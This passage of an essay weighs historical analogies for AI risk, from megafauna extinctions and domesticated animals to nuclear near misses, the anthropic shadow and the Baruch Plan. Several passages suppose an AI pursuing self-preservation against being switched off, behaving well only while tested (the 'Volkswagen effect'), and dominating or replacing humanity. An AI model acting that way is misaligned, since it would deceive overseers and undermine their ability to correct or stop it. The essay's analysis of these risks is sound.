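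North America is the hardest case, because people spread across it while the climate was changing sharply. Donald Grayson and David Meltzer see good evidence of people killing or scavenging animals from only five of the roughly three dozen genera that vanished there. In 2021 Mathew Stewart and colleagues found that the decline of large animals in North America tracked falling temperatures but not human numbers. Barnosky and colleagues thought people and climate had acted together in the northern continents.

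Islands provide clearer evidence. Ground sloths survived in the Caribbean for thousands of years after they vanished from the mainland, then disappeared after people reached the islands. New Zealand's moa, large flightless birds, died out within about two centuries of Polynesian settlement, with no great change in climate. Earlier ice ages had ended without comparable losses. People were very probably a major cause of the extinctions, though how much they contributed in North America is still uncertain.

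The hunters probably did not know they were wiping out species. Large mammals breed slowly, so hunters can eliminate a population over several centuries by killing slightly more animals each year than are born. This part of the history is relevant to AI because it shows that a more capable party can destroy a weaker one without hostility, as a side effect of getting what it wants.

The extinction rate depends on which animals one counts. Andermann and colleagues counted 351 mammal species that died out in the past 126,000 years. About 6,400 survive, so roughly 5% have been lost. Among genera of large animals, the figure is about 65%. Humans seem to belong with the large animals because they are large mammals that breed slowly, but hunters sought those animals for meat, and none of those species had eight billion members able to foresee the danger.

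### Gorillas, chickens and dogs

Humans have driven some animal species to extinction and bred others, such as cattle and chickens, in enormous numbers for food. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that livestock make up about 60% of the mass of mammals on Earth, humans 36%, and wild mammals 4%. Farmers slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year, most of them a few weeks old. Hinton said in a talk in Tenerife in October 2026 that people think they are more intelligent than chickens and therefore deny them rights (Magdaleno, 2026, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*).

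Dogs have done better than wolves. There are several hundred million dogs and perhaps a quarter of a million wolves, and many dogs live in comfort. But people decide which dogs may breed and when a sick one should die, and they have bred some to have faces so flat that they struggle to breathe.

Even among gorillas, one kind has recovered while another has declined. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, rangers, vets and tourism helped the number of mountain gorillas grow from about 250 in the early 1980s to 604 by 2016. A few hundred kilometres away, in eastern Congo, war and mining drew armed men into the forest, and researchers estimated that the number of Grauer's gorillas had fallen by 77% in twenty years, to 3,800. A later survey raised that estimate to about 6,800, which still means a steep fall. The two kinds of gorilla are about equally intelligent, so the gap in intelligence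 between gorillas and people cannot explain the difference.

Russell's claim about autonomy fits all these animals, since none controls its own future. The cases are much weaker evidence about how badly a dominated species will live. People who could accept a comfortable life without control will find them less alarming than people who think losing control is itself the catastrophe.

### Intelligence or accumulated culture

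The comparison with animals assumes that people gained their power through intelligence. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes it mostly to culture. People learn techniques from one another, improve them slightly and pass them on, so that after many generations a group knows far more than any member could have worked out alone. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved to death at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, but did not prepare it in the way that makes it safe.

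Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested the idea in 2007 by giving the same set of problems to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, number and cause, but were much better at learning a solution by watching someone else. The result supports Henrich, although small children's minds have years left to develop and the study doesn't compare adults.

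Developers train AI systems on an enormous amount of human writing, so the systems start with much of the knowledge people have accumulated. If culture explains human power, this starting knowledge matters, because a brilliant machine that had to discover everything for itself might be no more dangerous than Burke and Wills. Hinton also points out that copies of a system can each learn from different data and then pool what they have learned, which is faster than any human teaching. Some knowledge is hard to get from text, such as how to keep a chip factory running, and a system would still need people or robots with those skills. On Henrich's theory, one should therefore measure how much AI systems can learn from the human record and from each other, which may matter more than how clever any one of them is.

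Intelligence still matters in this account, because chimpanzees also learn from one another but have accumulated very little knowledge. Elephants, dolphins and apes are intelligent, but none of them has come to dominate a continent. Among other animals, greater intelligence seems to bring only modest power, so the human case may depend on crossing some threshold. An AI system well below that threshold would be like a clever ape, and one above it might be like people, but with only one species known to have crossed it, we have little idea where it lies.

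### Thousands of species, one dominant lineage

Humans dominate every other species of mammal, but this is only one case of a species with a large lead in intelligence coming to dominate the rest. The same lineage was the stronger party every time, and it used the same hands, language and tools. With one case, the rule of succession gives a probability of 2/3 that the next such species will also dominate. Treating the 6,000 dominated species as separate cases in favour of the encounter argument would instead give a probability of 6,001/6,002, or 99.98%, that the next weaker party will also be dominated.

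The larger count is useful for the different question of how species fare under human domination. Even for that question, the cases are far from independent, because one change in human habits, such as the spread of farming, affects thousands of species at once. Every case also reflects the behaviour of humans, who evolved to eat meat and compete for territory, so the cases cannot show how another kind of dominant mind would behave.

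A species can fail to control others that are much less intelligent. People have tried for centuries to get rid of rats, and mosquitoes still kill several hundred thousand people a year by spreading disease. These animals survive through large numbers, fast breeding and places to hide, but people breed too slowly to survive the same way.

Human society offers a different kind of counterexample. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot* (Withers and Burt, 2025) consists of two letters to The Guardian replying to Hinton. Rachel Withers thought that people should be more realistic about how little they control, and George Burt discussed slavery and political oppression. Slaveholders did not need to be cleverer than the people they enslaved, because they had weapons, laws and the support of other slaveholders.

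Rulers have often controlled advisers who were cleverer than they were. Cardinal Richelieu ran much of the French government for eighteen years, but he knew that Louis XIII could dismiss him at any time. Wilhelm II of Germany forced out Otto von Bismarck, a far more skilled politician, in 1890. Some advisers, however, have overthrown their rulers. In 751 Pepin the Short, whose family had long governed for the Merovingian kings of the Franks, deposed the last of them and took the throne.

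These cases show that the more intelligent party does not always rule. But the version of the question that Hinton put to Kantrowitz was about a "much smarter" thing, and Bismarck was not much smarter than Wilhelm in the way that a person is much smarter than a chicken. Wilhelm also had an army, a civil service and other able politicians to call on. A government might reproduce part of that arrangement by using some AI systems to watch others, if the watchers did not side with the systems they watched.

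### A chimpanzee or a golden retriever

In 2024, Matthew Barnett, who had objected to Kokotajlo's use of the conquests, criticized AI analogies more broadly. He argued that people present them as explanations but often use them as arguments. He listed ten, including aliens, an engineered virus, octopuses and the sorcerer's apprentice. In his view, such comparisons establish almost nothing about how real AI systems work, yet they leave listeners feeling that they understand those systems.

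One of Barnett's examples came from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had compared training an AI system to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming when young, but the adult could tear its owner's face off however well she treats it. Barnett asked why Cotra had chosen a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been an equally valid comparison. He accepted that the chimpanzee shows a carefully raised system could turn on people, but he saw no reason to prefer it to the retriever as evidence of how likely this is, except that it is more frightening.

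Barnett made a similar complaint about comparisons with evolution. Some researchers argue that natural selection shaped humans to have as many descendants as possible, yet people use contraception, so an AI system might also pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Barnett asked why they did not compare training with the way a person learns during their life. He cited Quintin Pope's objection that Stone Age and modern people are different individuals who each learned in their own surroundings, not one system trained in one setting and then moved to another.

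Barnett allowed that analogies can explain an idea or help someone picture it. But he argued that supporting a probability requires searching for every relevant member of the reference class, including those that evoke the wrong picture, and then calculating the base rate. He also accused people who worry about AI of a double standard, because they readily explain why an AI system is unlike a toaster or Google Maps but seldom examine their own comparisons as strictly. He wanted them to rely on detailed arguments about AI itself.

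He ended by describing the future he expected. AI systems would be born into human society, deliberately shaped to fill roles that people now fill, and trained on human data, so they would share many human concepts. They would work alongside people and befriend hundreds of millions of them. People would inspect the systems and select the ones they liked. He called this a simple extension of current trends.

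Several readers replied that this was an analogy too. Beings who are born into a society and shaped by it sound like children, and the comparison makes the rest of the description reassuring. One critic thought a hidden analogy was worse than an open one, because a listener can see an open one and look for its flaws. Barnett answered that he had labelled the passage as deliberately evocative and had not offered it as an argument. Another critic doubted that Barnett's forecast was any easier to justify than a comparison with other minds just because he called it a "straightforward extrapolation", since he had not set out his reasoning. That objection is fair, because a trend in today's systems is also a set of past cases, and someone still has to show that much more capable systems belong in the same group.

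One reply to the retriever comparison was that people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, and slowly. Jared Diamond counted 148 species of large wild plant-eating mammals that people might have domesticated, and they domesticated 14 of them, or about 9%. His count is close to the search that Barnett asked for, and it supports the chimpanzee comparison. But Barnett answered that people do not breed chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas training does select AI systems for it. In a Soviet experiment that began in 1959, researchers bred only the tamest silver foxes, and the share of pups that were eager for human contact reached 18% by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth.

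The two sides were estimating different things. Diamond's count suggests how often an animal that nobody chose for the purpose turns out to be suitable, and the foxes suggest what sustained selection can do. The foxes are the better comparison in one respect, because AI developers also select intensively. However, developers can select only for behaviour they observe, and an AI system, unlike a fox, may recognise that it is being tested.

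Other critics defended analogies more generally. Some said that a comparison should be judged by the particular point it supports, so asking whether AI is more like an alien or a dog overall makes no sense. Another argued that familiar comparisons are more dangerous, because someone who thinks of an alien knows that she is ignorant, while someone who thinks of today's chatbots may feel sure of what comes next. Barnett replied that "alien" also evokes a specific picture, often of a film creature bent on extermination.

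One critic accepted nearly all of Barnett's picture but still found the comparison with aliens useful. The critic disputed only Barnett's claim that engineering would directly determine how AI systems behave, which the critic thought would be false until researchers understood much better what happens inside them. This factual disagreement mattered more than the choice of which species to compare AI with.

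### Why people do not trade with ants

People who expect a superintelligence to ignore or destroy humanity often say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace's *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023) challenges the comparison by arguing that ants could do a great deal for people, such as cleaning places that are hard to reach or chasing other insects off crops. They could also agree to stay out of kitchens, which would save people the trouble of killing them. People don't make these deals because they cannot tell ants what they want or what they offer in return. This obstacle does not apply to AI systems, which can already talk with people.

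The greater honeyguide, a wild African bird, is good evidence for Grace's view. It leads people to bees' nests and eats the wax after they take the honey. Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues found in 2016 that when honey hunters in Mozambique made a traditional call, their chance of finding a nest with a bird's help was 54%, compared with 16% when they played other sounds. One simple signal is enough to make this exchange possible, despite the vast gap in intelligence between people and the birds. In parts of Africa where people can easily get sugar or keep their own bees, fewer now follow the birds.

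As the honeyguides show, communication makes trade possible, but the trade may end once the stronger party has a cheaper source. Horses understand many human commands, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, as tractors and cars replaced them. An economist could point out that the less productive party is always worth employing at some price, but for a horse that price had dropped below the cost of its feed. Unlike horses, people own property and can vote, and these rights would protect them as long as the stronger party respected them.

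Grace's argument removes one reason to expect the worst, but it leaves open whether a superintelligence would trust people to keep a bargain. Two AI systems might be able to inspect each other's code before making an agreement, but people cannot offer that kind of assurance.

### What difference it makes that people build AI

AI developers choose the data, the tests and the behaviour they reward, and they can discard a system that turns out badly. No other species, including the gorillas' ancestors, could shape what humans would want in this way, which is the biggest difference between the animal cases and AI. Hinton relies on it when he says that people might manage to make AI systems benevolent "because we're still in control" (quoted in August by Egan, 2026, in *Godfather of AI*).

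By then Hinton had turned his one exception into a proposal. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he called a mother controlled by her baby "the only model we have" of the arrangement people need (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He wanted companies to give AI systems "maternal instincts" and called this "the only good outcome" (Futurism, *Mommy Issues*). "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. Later that year he told Zhao (2025) that he had held this view for only a few months.

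He repeated the proposal throughout 2026. In Toronto he said that people should stop thinking of AI systems as assistants and "think of AIs as our mothers and us as the babies". One of his slides said that the systems should want people to realise "their full but rather limited potential", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. He called the idea the best he could do so far. In Tenerife that October he compared a system that could rewrite its own code to a mother with a crying baby. She may wish she could sleep, he said, but she would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer.

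Hinton's comparison of humanity and AI to a baby and its mother has weaknesses as a model of control. A baby's crying changes what its mother does, but she decides where it sleeps, what it eats and whether it goes outside. Humanity in that position might be safe and well loved, but it would have given up the supremacy and autonomy at stake in Russell's gorilla problem. Babies also grow up, while Hinton expects the gap between people and AI to widen.

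Real mothers are also less dependable than the comparison suggests. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy showed in *Mother Nature* (1999) that human mothers' care depends on circumstances, including how much help they have, and that some mothers under severe strain abandon their infants. Evolution favoured maternal care because children carry their mothers' genes. AI systems have no genetic link to people, so developers would have to create the attachment some other way. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable method of doing this.

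*Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* raises a different objection. Hinton thinks any capable system will work out for itself that it must survive to achieve its goals, whereas its care for people would be a preference added in training. The essay predicts that self-preservation will win when the two conflict. That does not follow for a system that wants to survive only to look after people, because it would have no reason to survive at their expense. But the conflict could be real for a system that had several goals and cared about people only somewhat.

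The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the claim that researchers are creating beings. In a reply to Hinton, he wrote that they are creating "interactive fiction" that predicts what real beings would say (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). If Marcus is right, it makes little sense to hope for a mother's love from an AI system. The system could still do harm while carrying out a task, since Russell's argument about goals does not require it to feel anything.

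Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has argued that AI systems will have no drive for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell answers that a machine will protect itself whatever its goal, because it cannot achieve the goal if someone switches it off. He thinks the problem is giving machines a fixed objective, since people cannot state what they want completely and correctly. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports an example that Hinton gave in September 2026. He said a moderately intelligent system told to reduce carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people, while a very intelligent one would realise that its makers wanted a better world for people to live in.

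An AI system could understand what its developers wanted without wanting it too. Even if they described the right goal perfectly, the system could learn a different one, because training rewards behaviour and many goals can produce the same behaviour during a test. For example, a system that cares about people and one that cares only about passing the test will both pass. Hinton calls a related problem the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker whose diesel engines detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

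Design is therefore an advantage, but how much it helps depends on how well developers can check what they have made. Breeders had thousands of years to correct their mistakes with dogs, and a dog that bit someone could not hide the bite or copy itself. People have no such experience with minds more capable than their own. "We've never made things that are smarter than ourselves," Hinton said in a CNN segment quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* (November 2026). He thought it would be foolish to keep developing them before people understood how to live with them.

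## Nuclear weapons since 1945

People have lived for 81 years with a technology that could kill much of humanity. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, but none has used one in war since those bombings. This is probably the best example for the track-record argument, because nuclear weapons are clearly dangerous.

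### What 81 quiet years rule out

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, so the rule of succession puts the chance of use in the next year at 1/83, or about 1.2%. The chance of no use is therefore 82/83 for the next year, 83/84 for the year after if the first passes without use, and so on. Multiplying the fractions for a hundred years gives 82/182, or a 45% chance of no use in a century. Someone who knew only the record and trusted the rule should therefore think it slightly more likely than not that somebody will use a nuclear weapon in that time.

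That answer depends partly on the rule's uniform prior. Another calculation avoids the prior by asking how high the annual risk could have been before such a long quiet record became a surprise. If the risk is *p* every year and the years are independent, the chance of 81 years without use is (1 − p)^81. Statisticians often treat an outcome as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance, so the limit is the value of *p* that solves

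(1 − p)^81 = 0.05.

The 81st root of 0.05 is about 0.964, so *p* is about 0.036, or 3.6% a year. The same formula gives the chance of a quiet record at other levels of risk.

| Risk of use each year | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of at least one use in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 84% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 99% |

The absence of any use of nuclear weapons in war since 1945 is strong evidence against an annual risk of 10%, but it barely helps distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%. It is only about twice as likely at the lower risk, so someone who began by considering the two equally likely would now give the lower one a 68% probability. Yet a 1% annual risk would be very serious, because it implies a 39% chance of nuclear use in the next fifty years.

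The starting date also makes the record look safer, because the count begins just after two cities were destroyed. Including 1945 as a year with nuclear use gives (1 + 1)/(82 + 2), or 2.4%, which is twice the earlier estimate.

Both calculations assume that the danger was the same every year. But only the United States had the bomb until 1949, and the world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s before falling to about 12,000 today. Much of the danger may also have been concentrated in a few crises. If the chance of nuclear war had been 56% in 1962 and zero in every other year, the chance of no nuclear war since 1945 would have been 44%, the same as under a steady risk of 1% a year. But if the risk were concentrated in crises, next year's risk would depend almost entirely on whether another one occurred.

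The years are also not independent. A faulty warning system stays faulty until somebody repairs it, and leaders who have been badly frightened may behave differently afterwards. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link in 1963 because of the crisis the year before. If the end of the Cold War changed the danger completely, only the 35 years since 1991 are relevant. The rule of succession then gives 2.7% for the next year, and the upper limit rises to 8.2%.

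### The submarine B-59

Counting the years without nuclear war also leaves out the dangerous incidents during them. On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left their northern base for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The captains had spoken instructions to use it if an American attack holed the hull, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research organisation that publishes declassified documents.

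The US Navy did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. It planned to signal submerged submarines to surface by dropping four or five harmless explosive charges, and the State Department sent this procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry. The Soviet commanders later said they never received it.

On 27 October, American ships surrounded one of the four submarines, B-59. Vadim Orlov, who led its radio-interception team, described the pursuit in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*. The batteries were almost flat, the temperature in most compartments reached 45 to 50°C, and men fainted in the foul air. After about four hours of explosions, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo, shouting that war might already have started above them. He then consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and the deputy political officer,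 and decided to surface.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, gave a different account in a 2012 interview, which the National Security Archive (2022) summarised. In his version, B-59 had already surfaced at night to charge its batteries when American aircraft flew low overhead, shining searchlights and firing their guns. Savitsky thought he was under attack, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed him down. Savitsky's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

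Orlov's story drew wide attention at the Havana conference in 2002. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reported that the archive's director, Thomas Blanton, said there that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". Neither Orlov's recollection nor the summary of Ketov's describes the vote that popular versions often add, in which three officers had to agree to a launch and Arkhipov alone refused.

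There is less evidence for this story than its fame suggests. Ketov was not aboard B-59, and Orlov did not see what happened on the conning tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only known public account, in 1997, he avoided the subject of nuclear use and said only that a captain in Savitsky's position could have dived and treated the encounter as war. The commanders' report from December 1962 does not mention the incident. Savitsky probably called for the torpedo, but nobody can say with confidence how close he came to firing it. A nuclear attack on American ships might have led to a general nuclear war, though only after further decisions in Washington and Moscow.

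### Petrov's false alarm

Soon after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre near Moscow that received the satellites' data. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, and relations with Washington were very bad.

According to a press account kept by the National Security Archive, Petrov believed that "nobody would have said a word against it" if he had reported an attack. He reported a malfunction instead. He later explained that a real first strike would hardly begin with five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had detected nothing. He also told reporters that he had a funny feeling in his gut.

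Investigators found that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as a launch, and that the software meant to filter out such reflections had failed. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reported that Petrov's superiors first praised him and later reprimanded him over paperwork. Petrov said the faults had embarrassed senior officers and scientists.

Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His report would have gone to commanders who could have checked it against radar, although they would have had only minutes to do so. When an organisation honoured Petrov in New York in 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither superpower would have used nuclear weapons on the basis of data from a single system. Russia had an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible, and it casts doubt on the popular view that Petrov alone prevented a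 nuclear war.

### Luck or safeguards

General George Butler, who took over the US Strategic Air Command in 1991, thought the world had avoided nuclear war through "some combination of skill, luck and divine intervention", and suspected it was mostly the last (quoted in Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*). Both incidents give some support to the view that luck mattered. If Ketov is right, the outcome on B-59 depended partly on who was standing on a stairway. Arkhipov could have sailed on any of the four submarines. Petrov believed his colleagues, all trained as professional soldiers, might have followed the warning system.

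The same incidents also show safeguards at work. Savitsky could not fire the torpedo by himself, and he had a senior colleague on board to consult. Petrov's job was to judge whether a warning was real, and he did it well. In November 1979, a training exercise run on live computers at the American air-defence headquarters in Colorado made screens show a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and saw no missiles. A system with several checks should produce many more near misses than disasters, as this one has so far.

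However, several checks can fail for the same reason. On B-59, every officer Savitsky might have consulted had gone through the same heat and explosions, and none of them could reach Moscow.

Near misses make it possible to split the risk of nuclear use into how often an incident reaches a last check and how often that check fails. If a false alarm or a frightened captain got that far once a decade, and the check failed one time in twenty, the risk would be 0.5% a year. Historians can estimate the first number from known incidents, but they can learn much less about the second. A check that failed 31% of the time would still have a 5% chance of working eight times out of eight.

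The absence of nuclear war suggests that these incidents were, on average, less likely to end in war than readers often assume. Ten incidents that each had a 25% chance of causing war would have left only a 6% chance of avoiding it. A reader who initially considered 25% and 2% equally likely to be the risk per incident should be 94% confident in the lower figure after ten peaceful outcomes. Governments may still be hiding other incidents, since the submarine commanders kept the story of B-59 quiet for almost forty years. Each further incident that ended peacefully would raise estimates of how often near misses happen but lower estimates of their average risk of war.

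Supporters of deterrence go further and say that the threat of retaliation kept the peace, because leaders knew that war would destroy their own countries. Jeff Kaufman's *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013) sets out this view and a common reply to it. The reply is that people would not be here to discuss deterrence if there had been a nuclear war, so their survival cannot show that deterrence worked. This reasoning would also undermine the calculation about the ten incidents, and any other use of the absence of nuclear war since 1945 as evidence.

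### The anthropic shadow

The reply relies on an observation selection effect. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people underestimate the risk of very destructive events when they judge it from the past, because the worst of those events would have left nobody to look back. They call the part of history hidden by this effect the anthropic shadow.

Their simplest model has a single possible catastrophe, such as an enormous volcanic eruption. It has a chance *P* of happening in a certain period, and humanity has a chance *Q* of surviving if it does. Given that people are alive now, the chance that the catastrophe happened in their past is

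PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

Ćirković and colleagues take *P*, the chance of the eruption, as 0.5 and *Q*, the chance that people survive it, as 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, the eruption would then happen on 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. Nothing would happen on the other 500. People would therefore be alive on 550 planets, and 50 of those planets, about 9%, would have had an eruption. The true chance was 50%, or 5.5 times as high. If nobody could survive an eruption, no one alive would find one in their planet's past, however high the risk had been.

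The paper mostly concerns natural hazards such as asteroids. It also criticises a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. If such a collision had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to make the argument. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had tried to get around this problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* using the ages of planets. If space were full of events that destroy planets and stop new ones forming, observers should expect to live on a planet that formed early. Because the Earth formed fairly late, they inferred that such events are extremely rare.

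### The case against the shadow

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the shadow makes essentially no difference to estimates of risk. He accepts that survivors will usually have seen fewer catastrophes than the true risk would lead them to expect. But their survival is also evidence that the risk is low, and he argues that the two effects cancel out.

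For example, suppose a planet has passed through 11 periods with one eruption and no extinction, and each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. A geologist there wants to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 or 1/11. Survival through all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1/11. Given survival, exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely if the chance is 1/2, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues emphasise. Together, the two favour 1/11 by about 72 to 1. Someone who got one head in 11 coin flips would reach the same 72 to 1 when deciding whether the coin's chance of heads was 1/11 or 1/2.

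The figure of 5.5 therefore applies if the geologist already knows that the chance is 1/2, in which case she should expect to find eruptions in about one period in eleven. It does not follow that she should infer a chance of 1/2 when she finds eruptions in one period in eleven.

People who believe in the shadow often compare it to fishing with a wide-meshed net, where catching only large fish is no evidence about whether there are small ones. Thomas replies that this depends on how the fisher got the net. If she knew that somebody had designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the wide mesh would itself be evidence that the pond had no small fish. Similarly, humanity's survival for long enough to study its past is evidence that the past was fairly safe.

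Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from a planet with no such danger. Unlike a person on Earth, she could have found everyone there dead. But both know the same history, so he sees no reason for them to estimate the risk differently. *Anthropics made easy?* reaches the same conclusion about nuclear weapons, that surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous.

Philosophers still disagree about how much people can learn from the fact that they exist, and about whether a theory becomes more or less probable for implying that there are many observers. Thomas expects this part of his argument to be controversial. He prefers to keep ordinary reasoning about chances, in which confidence that a coin with a known bias will land heads should not depend on whether heads would change the number of people. That seems reasonable, since it would be strange if the evidence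 from a coin flip depended on how many people were born afterwards.

Even if Thomas is wrong, the shadow over nuclear war is weak, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. With *P* at 0.5 and *Q* at 0.9, the formula of Ćirković and colleagues gives an underestimate of only about 6%, compared with a factor of 5.5 when *Q* is 0.1. Kaufman similarly points out that a world without a nuclear war is overrepresented among observers only by the ratio of its population to that of a world that had one. Suppose that nuclear war had a 90% chance of happening and would have left half as many people alive today. Among 100 possible worlds, 10 would have full populations and 90 would have half, so about 18% of people would live in a world without a war. That is more than 10%, but the absence of a war would still be surprising enough to count against a risk that high.

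The limit of 3.6% a year therefore needs little or no correction for observation selection. Its main weakness is that the record is short. Thomas discusses a study by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, who used the roughly 200,000 years of human existence to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes. Solving the same equation for 200,000 years gives an upper limit of about 0.0015% a year, but no technology that might end civilisation has a record that long.

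### Nuclear history as a model for governing AI

Many people who want to govern AI look to the history of nuclear weapons to see both what governments did and how often disaster struck. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 academic and policy works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early years of a new technology, competition between states, international institutions and agreements, and safety rules within a country.

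Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, finds that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even where the two technologies differ, including as a source of concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". In their proposal, states would hold back from a bid for superintelligence because rivals could sabotage the computers it depended on. The nuclear concept helps describe the proposal, but the long nuclear peace is not evidence that the proposal would work. Sabotaging a data centre would kill far fewer people than a nuclear strike, so a state might be quicker to try it.

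The history of nuclear weapons can also show what to avoid. Ord studied the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the bomb, and noted that Soviet spies obtained its secrets despite very tight security. He concluded that an AI developer should not count on secrecy to give it a long lead and put off safety work until just before it builds a powerful system. Other researchers have studied the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and many doubt that an AI agency could copy it. Inspectors can track uranium more easily than software, and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules.

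Hatz also finds that nuclear history makes bold proposals easier to discuss. In the 1940s serious people proposed that countries hand dangerous nuclear work to an international body, so a similar proposal for AI is less eccentric than it may sound. This precedent shows only that governments can consider such a plan, since none adopted it.

The review lists many differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and governments do not agree about its dangers as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. Researchers have responded by looking for a part of AI that resembles nuclear material, usually advanced chips, which are physical objects made by a few suppliers. Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that verifying an AI treaty might become about as manageable as nuclear verification if inspectors focused on chips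 and governments prepared the methods early. Girish Sastry and colleagues support controls on chips but point out that chips emit no radiation that inspectors could detect, and that anyone who obtains a finished model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can copy them.

Hatz argues that differences between nuclear weapons and AI can even make a warning more useful, since it helps to know that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is true, but a nuclear failure is a warning for AI only if both cases share the cause of the failure. Spies defeated secrecy at Los Alamos, and Ord's lesson applies to AI companies only if rivals can steal or rediscover their ideas just as easily. The review's method may also favour the comparison, because Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI. The 43 may therefore exclude writers who examined nuclear history and found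 no lessons for AI in it.

### The Baruch Plan and the problem of one case

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for controlling nuclear technology to the United Nations. An international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mining onwards, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

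In 2021, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the plan for lessons about AI. Hatz reports that they found the shock of the bomb briefly led powerful people to consider ideas that would normally have seemed naive. They attributed the loss of support to the growing Cold War, fears about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. They also warned that they were learning from a single case, and that the historical record might be biased.

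The warning matters because people draw different lessons from the failure. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and they conclude that rivals will reject an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. But in August 1945 Stalin had already ordered a large effort to build a bomb, and he might have refused even a fair plan. In that case, better terms could not have saved the plan, and the lesson for AI would concern the rival's aims. Nobody can rerun the 1946 negotiations with different terms or a different Soviet leader to test which lesson is right.

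Boudreaux and colleagues compare the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which most countries eventually joined. They argue that the treaty became possible because the superpowers could by then destroy each other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. The comparison is helpful, but the balance of power was not the only difference between the two cases. The Baruch Plan required the only country with the bomb to give it up, while the treaty let five countries keep theirs indefinitely in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament.

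## Past alarms that proved false and warnings that proved right

Hardly anyone after Hiroshima doubted that nuclear weapons were dangerous, but with many other technologies people argued about whether there was any danger at all. Supporters of the track-record argument point to the times when the worried side was wrong. Two groups have collected past warnings and reached opposite conclusions. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong listed 26 alarms and judged all of them false. The European Environment Agency published two volumes of cases, in most of which early warnings were right and governments were slow to act. At least seven hazards appear in both collections: asbestos, leaded petrol, the insecticide DDT, acid rain, second-hand smoke, mad cow disease, and CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer.

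### Twenty-six alarms

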